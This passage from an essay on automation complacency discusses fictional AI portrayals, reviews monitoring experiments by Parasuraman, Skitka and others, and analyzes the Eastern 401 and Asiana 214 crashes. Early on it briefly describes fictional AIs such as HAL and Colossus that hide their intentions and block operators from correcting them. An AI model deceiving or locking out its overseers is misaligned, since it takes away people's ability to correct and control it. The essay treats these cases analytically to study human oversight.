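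Nedry locks out the other staff when he disables the security system to steal embryos. The building's electronic locks release, as they should in case people need to escape, but the island's electric fences shut off too. Nedry has also tied up the phone lines and scrambled the security codes, and the remaining staff would need hours to undo what he did.

### What the stories leave out

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide to analyzing risky systems, lists four things that determine whether people can step in before an accident: the delay before the system does harm, how much of its state people can see, how often and how closely they look, and whether they can correct the problem once they find it. Films concentrate on correction. HAL, Colossus and WOPR block people who already know they must act. *Jurassic Park* gives more attention to what the staff can see and whether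 they look. None of the five stories centers on an operator who has plenty of time, an accurate display and a working switch but isn't looking.

The C-130 crew who sank 1,000 feet without noticing were in roughly that position. A film can't easily show this, because the audience would also have to watch a correct altimeter for hours. *2001* comes closest. *HAL Origins*, from the introduction to a 1997 book in which scientists examined the film, describes dull astronauts who sleepwalk through meetings and chat about ham sandwiches. But they become alert as soon as HAL reports a fault. It would be a better example of complacency if they missed a wrong reading because they had already seen a thousand correct ones.

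Fiction also favors machines with a will of their own. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) found that most screen stories about AI failure follow the *Terminator* films, in which a machine becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity, and it treated *Colossus* as a variation. Critics can read rebellion into stories that have none. Williamson places *Westworld* in a long history of "disobedient machines" that begins with the magic broom in Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. But the broom follows the apprentice's order to fetch water, and the house floods because he cannot make it stop, which is a lock-out that requires no will on the broom's part.

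### Using the films to think about automation

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), based on workshops with more than 150 experts, warned that exaggerated fears and humanlike robots can misinform public debate and so affect research and regulation. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, argued that ideas detached from the technology, including the fear of an uprising, can influence how people develop and regulate it. People who expect a rebellion may look for hostile behavior and overlook a counting program with a bad default. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) partly blamed the popularity of films about robot uprisings, which it said had overshadowed subtler stories such as *2001*, while serious writers on AI risk worry more about indifferent machines than hostile ones.

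There is little direct evidence that dramatic stories distract people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. That counts against a simple version of the objection, but the experiment measured the public's worries, not whether engineers design better alarms or operators check their instruments more often.

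Some researchers deliberately use the films in their arguments. In Clemson University's *Avoid ‘Terminator’-style doomsday by treating machines more like humans, researcher says*, human-factors psychologist Richard Pak said people are right to fear machines like HAL, and used such machines to argue for changing how engineers design automation. In *Artificial Intelligence / Human Intelligence*, Jacquemot (2025) opened a study of cognitive bias with HAL to ask whether the person or the machine should have the last word.

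The fullest attempt is *Taming HAL*, a 2003 book by Asaf Degani, a NASA specialist in flight-deck procedures. Degani treats HAL as an example of automation that gets into trouble without alerting its operators, then turns to ordinary devices, ships and aircraft. Control Global's *Is Your HMI Lying to You?* (2004), a review for process engineers, highlights an autopilot that compensates for ice on the wings until it reaches its limit and disengages, leaving the pilots barely in control of the aircraft.

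The comparison with HAL is useful but limited, because HAL deliberately hides its intentions, while the autopilot only lacks a way to report that it is near its limit. Designers can fix that with a clear warning, which would not have made HAL safer. Degani also warned that people who trust a reliable system can become complacent and may even dismiss signs that it is failing. HAL's crew are a poor example of this, because they begin to doubt a computer with a perfect record after one suspected mistake.

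## Experiments on how well people watch a reliable machine

Unlike incident reports, experiments can measure how well people watch an automated system. Researchers can choose when the machine fails and ask a second group to catch the same faults without the machine. The difference between the groups shows how many faults people miss because the machine is there.

### An early test that found little difference

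In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration planned to give air traffic controllers computers that would warn them of possible collisions. *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) tested whether people would come to depend on these warnings and search less carefully. Forty students each spent two hours at a simulated radar console showing 16 aircraft on two flight paths. They had to find pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant constantly comparing numbers. For half of the students, a computer announced 22 of the 24 pairs, missing one early on and another near the end. The researchers had warned these students that it would miss a few.

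The students with the computer found 35 of the 40 pairs it missed (two for each of 20 students), and the students without it found 36 of the same 40. The computer's users took twice as long to find the first missed pair, 28 seconds against 14. By the end of the session the times were 26 and 24 seconds, too close to show a real difference. The gap shrank over the two hours, although Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that it would grow.

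They suggested that the students saw themselves as the computer's backup and tried hard. The task may also have helped, because all the students had to watch for three Xs replacing an aircraft's altitude, which gave even those with a computer a reason to keep looking at the altitudes. With only 40 chances in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points, though probably not one of fifty.

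### Three tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, published four years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people more to do and found a difference of about fifty points. Their volunteers worked on a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centered, managed the fuel in several tanks, and watched a set of engine gauges. A computer detected engine faults and dealt with them, but it missed some, and the volunteers had to catch those. For some volunteers, the computer caught a constant share of the faults, either 87.5 percent or 56.25 percent. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

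Volunteers whose computer had constant reliability caught 33 percent of the faults it missed, while those whose computer's reliability kept changing caught 82 percent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. The two groups' computers were about equally reliable on average, so a better machine does not explain the difference. When a computer's reliability rises and falls, its user has a reason to keep checking it.

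In a second experiment, people only had to watch the engine gauges. They caught nearly all the faults the computer missed, whether or not its reliability varied.

Parasuraman and colleagues therefore explained the misses as attention moving to other work rather than laziness. If a reliable computer made people idle, those with only the gauges to watch should have done badly too, and Mackworth's vigilance experiments suggest that boredom might even have made them do worse. People missed faults when they also had to work the joystick and manage the fuel. The joystick target drifted away within seconds if nobody corrected it, whereas the computer usually handled the gauges, so it was reasonable to look at the gauges less. This explanation also fits the earlier air traffic result, because those students had one screen to watch and nothing to steer. In NASA's study of altitude alerts, analysts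 listed distraction far more often than complacency, but the experiment suggests that the two are often hard to separate.

The 1993 computer missed many faults in each session, far more than most safety equipment does. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman made the computer fail only once. People doing all three tasks were again more likely to miss the failure than people who only watched the engine, and they did worse when the failure came late in the session. One failure per person provides little data, but it is closer to what a pilot or plant operator faces.

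In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey combined these findings with work on automation bias. They proposed that both problems arise when people give too little attention to the evidence behind a machine's output. How closely people check depends on their attitudes, how much else they have to do, and how well and how consistently the machine works. Each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one seems safer. Noticing a failure makes skipping checks seem less safe, but a very reliable machine rarely fails.

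The model also covers people who look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. In *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* (1997), Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested an easy remedy by moving the engine gauges to the center of the screen. People still missed the computer's failures, so putting a display in front of people does not ensure they use it.

### When the machine is silent or wrong

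The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied both omission errors, in which people miss an event that the machine fails to announce, and commission errors, in which they follow its wrong advice. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, described an experiment with 80 students. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed one button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid did not announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

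Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3 percent). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65 percent). Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Overconfidence in the aid does not explain this well, because its users thought on average that it announced only about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Users who said they had let the aid take over responsibility for the gauges and markers made more errors of both kinds. Skitka asked them about this after the session, so some may have been explaining mistakes they already knew about.

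One result does not fit the attention account well. If people with the aid moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better, but their tracking was not significantly better. Perhaps the target was too erratic for extra attention to help, or they paid less attention overall. The experiment did not record where they looked.

The aid still improved the total score. Its users responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the other group. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the 12 where it was silent or wrong. If an error on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary one, the students would have been better off without the aid.

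Professional pilots also acted on false warnings. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) described simulated flights in which the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. The article also cited another team's experiment, in which 75 percent of crews with an automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of those with a paper one.

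Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that the pilots, when describing their decisions, tended to remember signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An investigator who asks a crew whether they checked the other instruments may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

### Two people watching

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, on the same kind of simulation. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31 percent. Pairs did no better than people working alone on either kind of error, although two people who each missed 31 percent of events independently would both miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same conclusion about pairs in a journal article on the experiment.

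The pairs may have failed because each person left some of the checking to the other. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it also occurs in groups that work without a machine. The experiment also distracted the second person with a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, meant to stand in for a co-pilot's other duties. A second person whose only job was to watch might have done better, as the monitoring-only group did in 1993. The participants were students who had just learned the task, though Skitka mentions a parallel study that found the same errors in professional crews.

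### Slower recovery after automatic control

A person who notices a failure still has to take over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that recommends choices using stored rules. The system's role ranged from giving advice to having full control. It then failed, and people had to make the decisions themselves.

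People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide after the failure, and understanding was worse when the system had been fully in control. They could still report basic facts about the situation but were less able to say what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a change from active to passive thinking. Someone watching a computer choose a route can follow along without comparing the options, which they would have to do if they were choosing it themselves. Bainbridge had argued that operators need to know the current state of a plant before they can take it over, and this experiment gave her argument some direct support.

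Endsley and Kaber tested more ways of dividing the work in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They split the task into four parts (watching the displays, thinking of options, choosing one and carrying it out) and gave different combinations to a computer. While the computer worked, their 30 volunteers performed best when it carried out the actions. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. The best division of work for everyday performance may therefore differ from the best one for keeping people ready for a breakdown.

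### Why a larger share missed can still mean fewer accidents

People often catch a smaller share of a machine's failures when the failures are rare. But a more reliable machine also has fewer failures for people to miss, so it is not necessarily more dangerous.

Suppose a fleet of aircraft has 1,000 engine faults a year, and an accident follows whenever the automatic monitor and the crew both miss the same fault. The figures in this example are invented.

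| Monitor | Faults it misses | Share of those that crews also miss | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 20 percent | 20 |
| Much better | 10 | 70 percent | 7 |
| Slightly better | 90 | 30 percent | 27 |

With the much better monitor, crews miss 70 percent of the faults left to them, up from 20 percent, yet accidents fall from 20 to 7. Accidents would fall even if the crews caught nothing, because the monitor misses only 10 faults. With the slightly better monitor, accidents rise. It misses a tenth fewer faults than the original, but the share of the remaining faults that crews miss grows by half.

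The total depends on the machine's miss rate multiplied by the crew's. Improving the machine lowers the total if the machine's miss rate falls by a larger factor than the crew's rises. Real cases are more complicated, partly because the faults that a good monitor still misses may be unusual ones that people also find harder to recognize. And if people recover more slowly after relying on the machine, as Endsley and Kiris found, some of the faults that crews notice will still end in accidents.

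### Is complacency a scientific concept?

Some safety researchers think "complacency" explains nothing. *Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) uses it as the main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that sounds right but does not break the problem into parts that anyone can measure. *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) criticizes related ideas about automation.

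They argued that the term "complacency" replaces one label with another. Suppose an investigator says that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency. Asked how they know the pilot was complacent, the investigator points to the missed warning. No evidence could prove an explanation like this wrong, and people can apply it to almost any accident. It also makes the operator's character the cause. If the investigation stops there, nobody asks why the display was hard to read or why the pilot had so much else to do.

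Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They pointed to a large body of experiments and said that researchers could measure situation awareness, workload and trust through behavior, physical responses and people's own ratings. They also argued that these concepts are separate from performance. For example, a researcher can record how often someone looks at a gauge whether or not it ever shows a fault, and so does not have to infer a lack of checking from an accident.

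The experiments show that the idea of complacency could be disproved, which its critics denied. Thackray and Touchstone predicted complacency and did not find it. In 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues found it when people had three tasks, but not when they had only one. The critics' case about accident reports is stronger, because finding that people in general check less under certain conditions does not show that a particular crew checked too little. The 1993 result also supports part of their complaint, since similar people watched well or badly depending on what else they had to do.

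Later work on automation bias raises a similar objection to the term "over-reliance". Alberdi and colleagues, in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (2009), warned that the term can lead organizations to the wrong remedy. It suggests that people trust the machine too much and need correcting, when several different mechanisms may be causing their errors. The paper draws partly on a case study of computer support in health care.

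### How much checking is enough?

Calling someone complacent implies that they should have checked more, but it doesn't specify how much checking would have been enough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines automation bias as a tendency to rely on AI systems too much, which also leaves open how much is too much.

Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that researchers should test for complacency by comparing people with an ideal observer, who divides attention among several tasks as well as possible. Even that observer would miss some faults, so a missed fault does not by itself show that a person was complacent. The only way to catch every brief fault on one gauge is to watch it constantly and neglect the rest.

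Skitka's experiment shows how often people may need to check. A gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. Someone who glanced at it every 17 seconds would catch about 59 percent of these faults and miss about 41 percent, the same share that the aid's users missed across all the events it did not announce. Checking every 17 seconds is fairly frequent for a person who is also steering, but it was too little for this task, because students without an aid had to use the same joystick and missed only 3 percent.

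The standard is easier to set when a machine gives a diagnosis that people can verify. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. The researchers worked out which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, then counted how many of them people checked. People checked too few, and those who checked the fewest were the most likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. The method is less useful for studying routine monitoring, where there is no single decision to confirm and the operator has to judge how often to look.

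### What reduces the errors

Telling people to check an automated aid has little effect by itself. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, the researchers told some people that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. The two groups followed similar numbers of the six wrong instructions, 3.84 and 3.31 on average. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference either. A third group, which was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group but still more than two in five. Nothing the researchers tried reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed.

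These results explain the different conclusions about training. The 2010 review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Neither conclusion rules out that training reduces these problems. Training may help more when the machine gives wrong advice than when it gives none, because the advice reminds people to check it. Without advice, people have to remember to check on their own.

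People seem to monitor a machine better after experiencing its failures than after being warned about them. Bahner and colleagues let some people encounter wrong diagnoses during training, and these people later checked more of the readings, though still not always enough. The computer whose reliability varied in the 1993 experiment may have helped for a similar reason, because it repeatedly gave people failures to find. It would be unwise to make a real safety monitor less reliable for part of every hour, but an employer can create harmless failures. Airport security does something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then telling the screener that the weapon was not there.

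In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy returned the engine gauges to manual control for ten minutes in the middle of a session. People caught more of the computer's failures after it took over again. Bainbridge had suggested regular manual control to preserve skill, and it appears to help with attention as well. Parasuraman and Riley listed the visibility of an automated system's state among the things that affect how well people monitor it, along with workload and the system's consistency.

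Experiments in holding people accountable have had mixed results. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made students answerable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and both groups made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they tried to make professional pilots accountable. But pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to say that they feel responsible. The added pressure may have affected only the students because airline pilots already know they will have to answer for their mistakes.

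## Crews who stopped watching the instruments: Eastern 401 and Asiana 214

In the experiments, people overlooked a machine's failures mainly when other work competed for their attention. Two airliners crashed in similar circumstances in 1972 and 2013. Both crews had accurate instruments and working controls, but nobody acted on the readings until it was too late. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both accidents and used the flight recorders to time, to the second, most of what each crew missed.

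### Eastern Air Lines 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami from New York with 176 people on board. When the crew lowered the landing gear, the green light to confirm that the nose wheel was down and locked did not come on. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973), they tried the gear again without success, told the tower they would have to circle, and climbed to 2,000 feet. Controllers then turned them west over the moonless Everglades.

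At 11:36 the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer took out the light's lens assembly and jammed it while trying to put it back. The captain helped with the lens and sent the second officer to a compartment under the cockpit floor, where an optical sight showed the rods that line up when the nose wheel locks. An Eastern maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit joined the discussion and later went below too. All four were working on the light, and the captain had not told anyone to watch the instruments.

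The autopilot had meanwhile stopped holding the aircraft's altitude. The aircraft dipped 100 feet, starting 288 seconds before the crash, and about half a minute passed before a nose-up correction. Then, 160 seconds before the crash, somebody began reducing engine power and the aircraft started down again. At 94 seconds before the crash, a half-second chime signaled that the aircraft was 250 feet off its selected altitude. The cockpit recording contains the chime but no comment on it from the crew.

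About a minute later, a controller saw the flight listed at 900 feet on the radar display. The display sometimes gave wrong heights for up to three sweeps, so the controller did not treat this as an emergency and asked only how things were "comin' along out there". The crew said they would like to come back, and began a turn. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude," and asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet. The captain replied, "Hey, what's happening here?"

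The crash killed 99 people, and two survivors died of their injuries more than a week later. The nose wheel had been down and locked all along, but both bulbs in its indicator light had burned out. The second officer had seen nothing through the sight because the wheel well was dark. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in *Lockheed Model L-1011* that the wheel well lamp had a switch on the captain's panel, and that the crew apparently thought it came on by itself.

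The aircraft sank fairly slowly at first, at an average of roughly 850 feet a minute between the chime and the controller's reading, and then at about 1,500 feet a minute. Anyone who looked at the altimeter during that time would have seen the problem.

### How altitude hold switched off

A pilot could override the L-1011's altitude hold by pushing or pulling the control column with about 15 pounds of force. The autopilot stayed on but changed to a mode called control wheel steering, in which it held the angle of the nose and let the pilot change that angle with light pressure. The lever that engaged the autopilot did not move. The only signs of the change were a light going out and the letters "ALT" disappearing from the pilots' panels.

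The NTSB thought the captain might have released the altitude hold by leaning on the control column as he turned to give the second officer an order, since the plane dipped at about that time. It never established who or what released the hold.

The release of altitude hold and a later reduction in power together brought the aircraft down. The NTSB believed that one or both pilots pulled back the throttles on purpose, probably because the aircraft was going faster than the 160 to 170 knots they wanted. With altitude hold on, the autopilot would have raised the nose to stay at 2,000 feet, and the aircraft would have slowed down. In control wheel steering, the autopilot made no such correction, so the aircraft descended when power was reduced. A pilot who thought altitude hold was on could reduce power, see the speed respond, and have little reason to check the altimeter.

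According to the FAA, Eastern had set up the L-1011's altitude alert so that its flashing amber light did not work below 2,500 feet, possibly to avoid nuisance alerts. At 2,000 feet, the crew therefore had only the half-second chime. One of the aircraft's two autopilot computers needed 15 pounds of force to release altitude hold, and the other needed 20. With the captain's autopilot engaged, a push between those figures would have released the hold while the first officer's panel still displayed "ALT". The NTSB did not consider this mismatch critical because it believed the crew were using the first officer's autopilot, which would have changed both panels correctly.

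### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul came in to land at San Francisco in good visibility with 307 people on board. The radio beam that guides aircraft down at the correct angle was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent partly by eye, helped by lights beside the runway. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that the captain who was flying had 9,684 flight hours but was still training on the 777, with only eight flights in it. The supervising captain had never flown as an instructor before. A third pilot sat behind them as an observer.

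The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) reports that the crew let the aircraft get too high after a controller asked them to keep up their speed until five miles from the runway. At that point they were about 400 feet above the correct path and had to descend and slow down at the same time. The trainee tried to do this with flight level change mode, in which the autopilot and the autothrottle (the system that moves the engine thrust levers) take the aircraft to a selected altitude.

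The trainee expected the mode to reduce thrust and steepen the descent. But less than a minute earlier, the trainee had set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height the crew would climb to if they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the automation raised the nose and moved the thrust levers forward to climb.

The trainee switched off the autopilot, pulled the levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. When a pilot overrides the levers in flight level change, the autothrottle enters a mode called HOLD and cuts power to the motors that move the levers. It stays on but no longer controls speed. "HOLD" appeared at the top of both pilots' displays, with a green box around it for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed.

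A few seconds later, the crew unknowingly had a chance to undo this. The flight directors are guidance bars on the pilots' displays, and Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching both off on a visual approach, then turning the instructor's or co-pilot's back on. Because the autopilot was already off, switching both off would have reset the autothrottle to controlling speed, but the instructor switched off only the trainee's. According to *Operational Factors*, a set of slides by the NTSB's investigators, Boeing's manuals did not mention the practice.

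### The last 35 seconds

The trainee had selected a target speed of 137 knots. The figures below come from the NTSB's timeline, except for the height and speed at seven seconds, which come from the investigators' slides. *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* (Albright, 2020) reproduces much of the timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 500 | 137 | Speed is on target but falling, with the engines at idle |
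| 26 | 331 | 130 | Runway lights signal slightly too low |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | Runway lights signal far too low |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | Low-speed alert sounds |
| 7 | 90 | 110 | Instructor says "speed" and adds power |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | Lowest speed, with the control column shaking to warn of a stall |

Asiana 214's speed fell to 34 knots below its target of 137 knots. About 28 seconds passed after it dropped below the target before anyone clearly called "speed". The tail struck the seawall in front of the runway and broke off. Three passengers died, and 49 people were seriously injured.

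The pilots noticed the low speed before anyone mentioned it. In *Lasting Impact*, Rosenkrans (2015) quotes NTSB investigator William Bramble, who estimated that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect it and the trainee at least 24. The instructor remembered seeing about 120 knots at 200 feet and wondering whether the autothrottle was working. But the instructor's next words were "it's low", which could refer to height or speed. According to Lacagnina, the trainee apparently thought the instructor meant height and pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further.

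The instructor added power ten seconds after noticing the low speed. The NTSB's tests showed that the aircraft would probably have cleared the wall if the crew had abandoned the landing 11 seconds before impact, but they began to do so only about seven seconds before. They passed 200 feet about 18 seconds before impact, so they still had time to save the aircraft after noticing the speed. Rosenkrans reports that each captain thought the other was responsible for deciding to abandon the landing.

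### What the crew believed

In interviews the trainee said that the 777's autothrottle was always working. The trainee said it would take over again after a pilot moved the levers by hand and let go, and would never let the speed fall below a safe minimum. The trainee had flown the Airbus A320 and thought the 777 had similar protection.

This was partly true. According to Informa Markets, if a pilot disconnects the autothrottle with the switch on the levers, it "wakes up" and adds power when the aircraft gets too slow. It does not do this if it is still connected but in HOLD. The trainee had seen the feature work in a simulator and was "astonished" by it, but a demonstration like this doesn't teach pilots when the protection is missing.

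Other Asiana pilots misunderstood the mode. The NTSB asked several instructors what the autothrottle would do after the trainee's sequence of actions, or a similar one. One expected it to keep controlling speed and another did not know, but two answered correctly. A contract simulator instructor who had taught Asiana crews since 2006 learned about this gap in speed control only in 2012, when Boeing updated its manual. A ground instructor, who called the behavior an "anomaly", said the trainee's class had been warned about it. Roger Cox, another of the investigators, told Rosenkrans's audience of safety specialists that the airline had neither changed its manuals nor asked Boeing about it.

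The pilots believed the autothrottle was controlling speed, so they reasonably gave more attention to the runway, the checklist and the descent. They also had to ask for landing clearance at 600 to 700 feet. The trainee watched the runway lights closely for fear that four red ones would mean failing the training flight. Bramble linked this to the shift of attention that the experiments had found.

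The trainee also missed cues that pilots can feel through the controls. Pilots normally adjust a setting called trim so that they do not have to keep pulling on the control column, and they feel the column grow heavier as the aircraft slows. This trainee had not trimmed and was already pulling with a force of 15 or 20 pounds, so a few more pounds were hard to notice. Albright believes that the trainee also did not have a hand on the thrust levers, and so could not feel that they were at idle.

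### Crew, training and design

The NTSB named only the crew in its probable cause for Eastern 401. It cited their "failure" to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes and to detect the descent in time, and said that preoccupation with the landing gear light had distracted them. In a separate finding, it faulted the captain for not making sure that one pilot was always monitoring the flight.

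The rest of the report was more balanced. The crew had not known how little force could change the aircraft's attitude in control wheel steering, and the NTSB learned that other pilots hadn't either. Eastern taught the mode in training but did not allow pilots to use it in service, which "might have compromised" their ability to understand it. Even so, the NTSB called the training program adequate and asked only for more frequent checks of students' progress. It also wrote that pilots relied on the autopilot more than its designers and certifiers had anticipated, and that they watched the instruments less when urgent tasks came up.

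The NTSB's probable cause for the Asiana 214 crash lists four crew errors: the pilots mismanaged the descent, the trainee accidentally switched off automatic speed control, they did not monitor the airspeed adequately, and they abandoned the landing too late. But the first contributing factor it listed was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The others were nonstandard communication, the trainee's lack of preparation for visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

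Asiana wanted more emphasis on the aircraft's role in the crash. It called the 777's warning that the autothrottle had stopped maintaining speed "inadequate", according to AIN's *Asiana critical Boeing 777s autothrottle design* (2014). KQED reported that the airline accepted its crew's failure to monitor speed as the likely cause, but argued that the pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the plane fast enough. US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem.

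Albright blames the crew's poor understanding of the autothrottle and little experience of visual approaches, not too much reliance on automation. The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, combined the two explanations, saying that the crew "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand", the pilots' association AOPA reported. The evidence supports Hart. The crew's misunderstanding explains why they felt safe looking elsewhere, but Asiana's rules required a check that did not depend on understanding the autothrottle. At 500 feet the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute, against a limit of 1,000, and its engines were at idle, either of which was a reason to abandon the landing.

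According to the investigators' slides, nobody made the required callouts at 500 feet. But pilots across the industry were used to ignoring the limits without consequence, since about 97 percent of unstable approaches continued to a landing.

### Distraction and a misunderstood mode

Distraction and mode confusion both played a part in each accident. Eastern 401 is usually blamed on distraction and Asiana 214 on a misunderstood mode, which is broadly right. But the Eastern crew also confused modes when they reduced power as if altitude hold were on, and the Asiana pilots were too busy to notice a mode change that their displays showed correctly.

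In both cockpits, a pilot's movement probably switched off the function everyone was relying on. Neither system sounded an alarm about the change itself. A small word appeared in a green box on the Asiana flight, and one disappeared from a panel on the Eastern flight. People are more likely to notice a word appearing than disappearing, but neither signal was much use to pilots who were looking elsewhere.

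The crews could have recovered without knowing which mode they were in. Whatever the automation is doing, an altimeter falling through 1,500 feet means the aircraft is descending, and 120 knots is too slow for an approach with a target speed of 137. Checking altitude and airspeed is therefore a better safeguard than checking the mode alone. Crews still need to understand the modes, because what they believe about the automation affects how often they check those readings.

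Eastern's crew needed somebody assigned to watch the instruments. Asiana's instructor had that job, but was also setting flaps, running the checklist and teaching. Rosenkrans reports that the training had blurred the two captains' roles, with the instructor initiating more actions than usual and the trainee deferring. The instructor was probably busy with the flap lever when the trainee selected flight level change without announcing it.

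### What changed in the cockpit

Eastern 401 helped bring about crew resource management, training in how a crew divides its work and speaks up about problems. According to the FAA, captains in 1972 had absolute control, and other crew members generally waited for orders. Under the new approach, one pilot flies and watches the instruments while the others deal with a fault. The change took years. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew in Portland, Oregon, concentrated on a landing gear problem until the aircraft ran out of fuel, and ten people died. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, United adopted the training in 1981, and the FAA later made it compulsory.

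The FAA also says the accident led to a change in Eastern's altitude alert, which apparently then had to flash below 2,500 feet as well. The L-1011 got a switch, next to the optical sight, for the wheel-well light. In its report the NTSB had urged the FAA to speed up its rule on ground proximity alarms, but Congress required them only after an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia in 1974. The NTSB also asked for procedures to help controllers warn a crew whose altitude looked wrong. This was a sensible second check, because the later NASA study of altitude alerts found that controllers were often the first to notice an error.

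In its current account of Eastern 401, the FAA asks more of designers than the NTSB did in 1973. It concludes that an accidental change of autopilot mode should be "compelling and unmistakable" to the crew.

The NTSB made 27 recommendations after Asiana 214. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the board asked the FAA to require better 777 training, including a demonstration of when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. It also asked for a special review of the 777's speed control, so that manufacturers could make such systems more intuitive.

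In 2010, the NTSB had asked for low-speed alerts on all commercial aircraft, according to the FAA's *Colgan Recommendations* (2022). After the Asiana crash, it also asked for alerts that take account of the phase of flight. The 777's low-speed alert had sounded, but its designers had intended it for cruising, where a crew has height to spare. Near the ground, an alert needs to allow for the time idling engines take to produce power.

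The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots switched off system that might have averted crash* (2014) reported that Asiana promised more simulator practice at landing without automatic guidance. The airline also added straight-in visual approaches to its training. Its policy had been to use automation as much as possible, and its pilots usually kept the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The NTSB wanted them to fly by hand more often, partly to keep their flying skills from declining.

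Airlines now commonly call the second pilot the "pilot monitoring" instead of the "pilot not flying". Since 2019, section 121.544 of the US aviation regulations has required a pilot who is at the controls but not flying to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's procedures. Asiana's instructor was already the pilot monitoring, and the rule cannot ensure that a pilot in that role has time to monitor.

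Air traffic controllers face a similar problem. In an article allAfrica carried in August 2026, Cindy Hendrikse, an aviation law researcher and former air traffic services officer, described a survey of controllers in several countries. The survey identified complacency, overreliance and declining manual skills as concerns. It relies on controllers' own accounts of their work, so it cannot establish how often they miss errors. Hendrikse also found that no explicit international standard requires national regulators to certify automated air traffic control systems.

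### Autopilots that hide a developing problem

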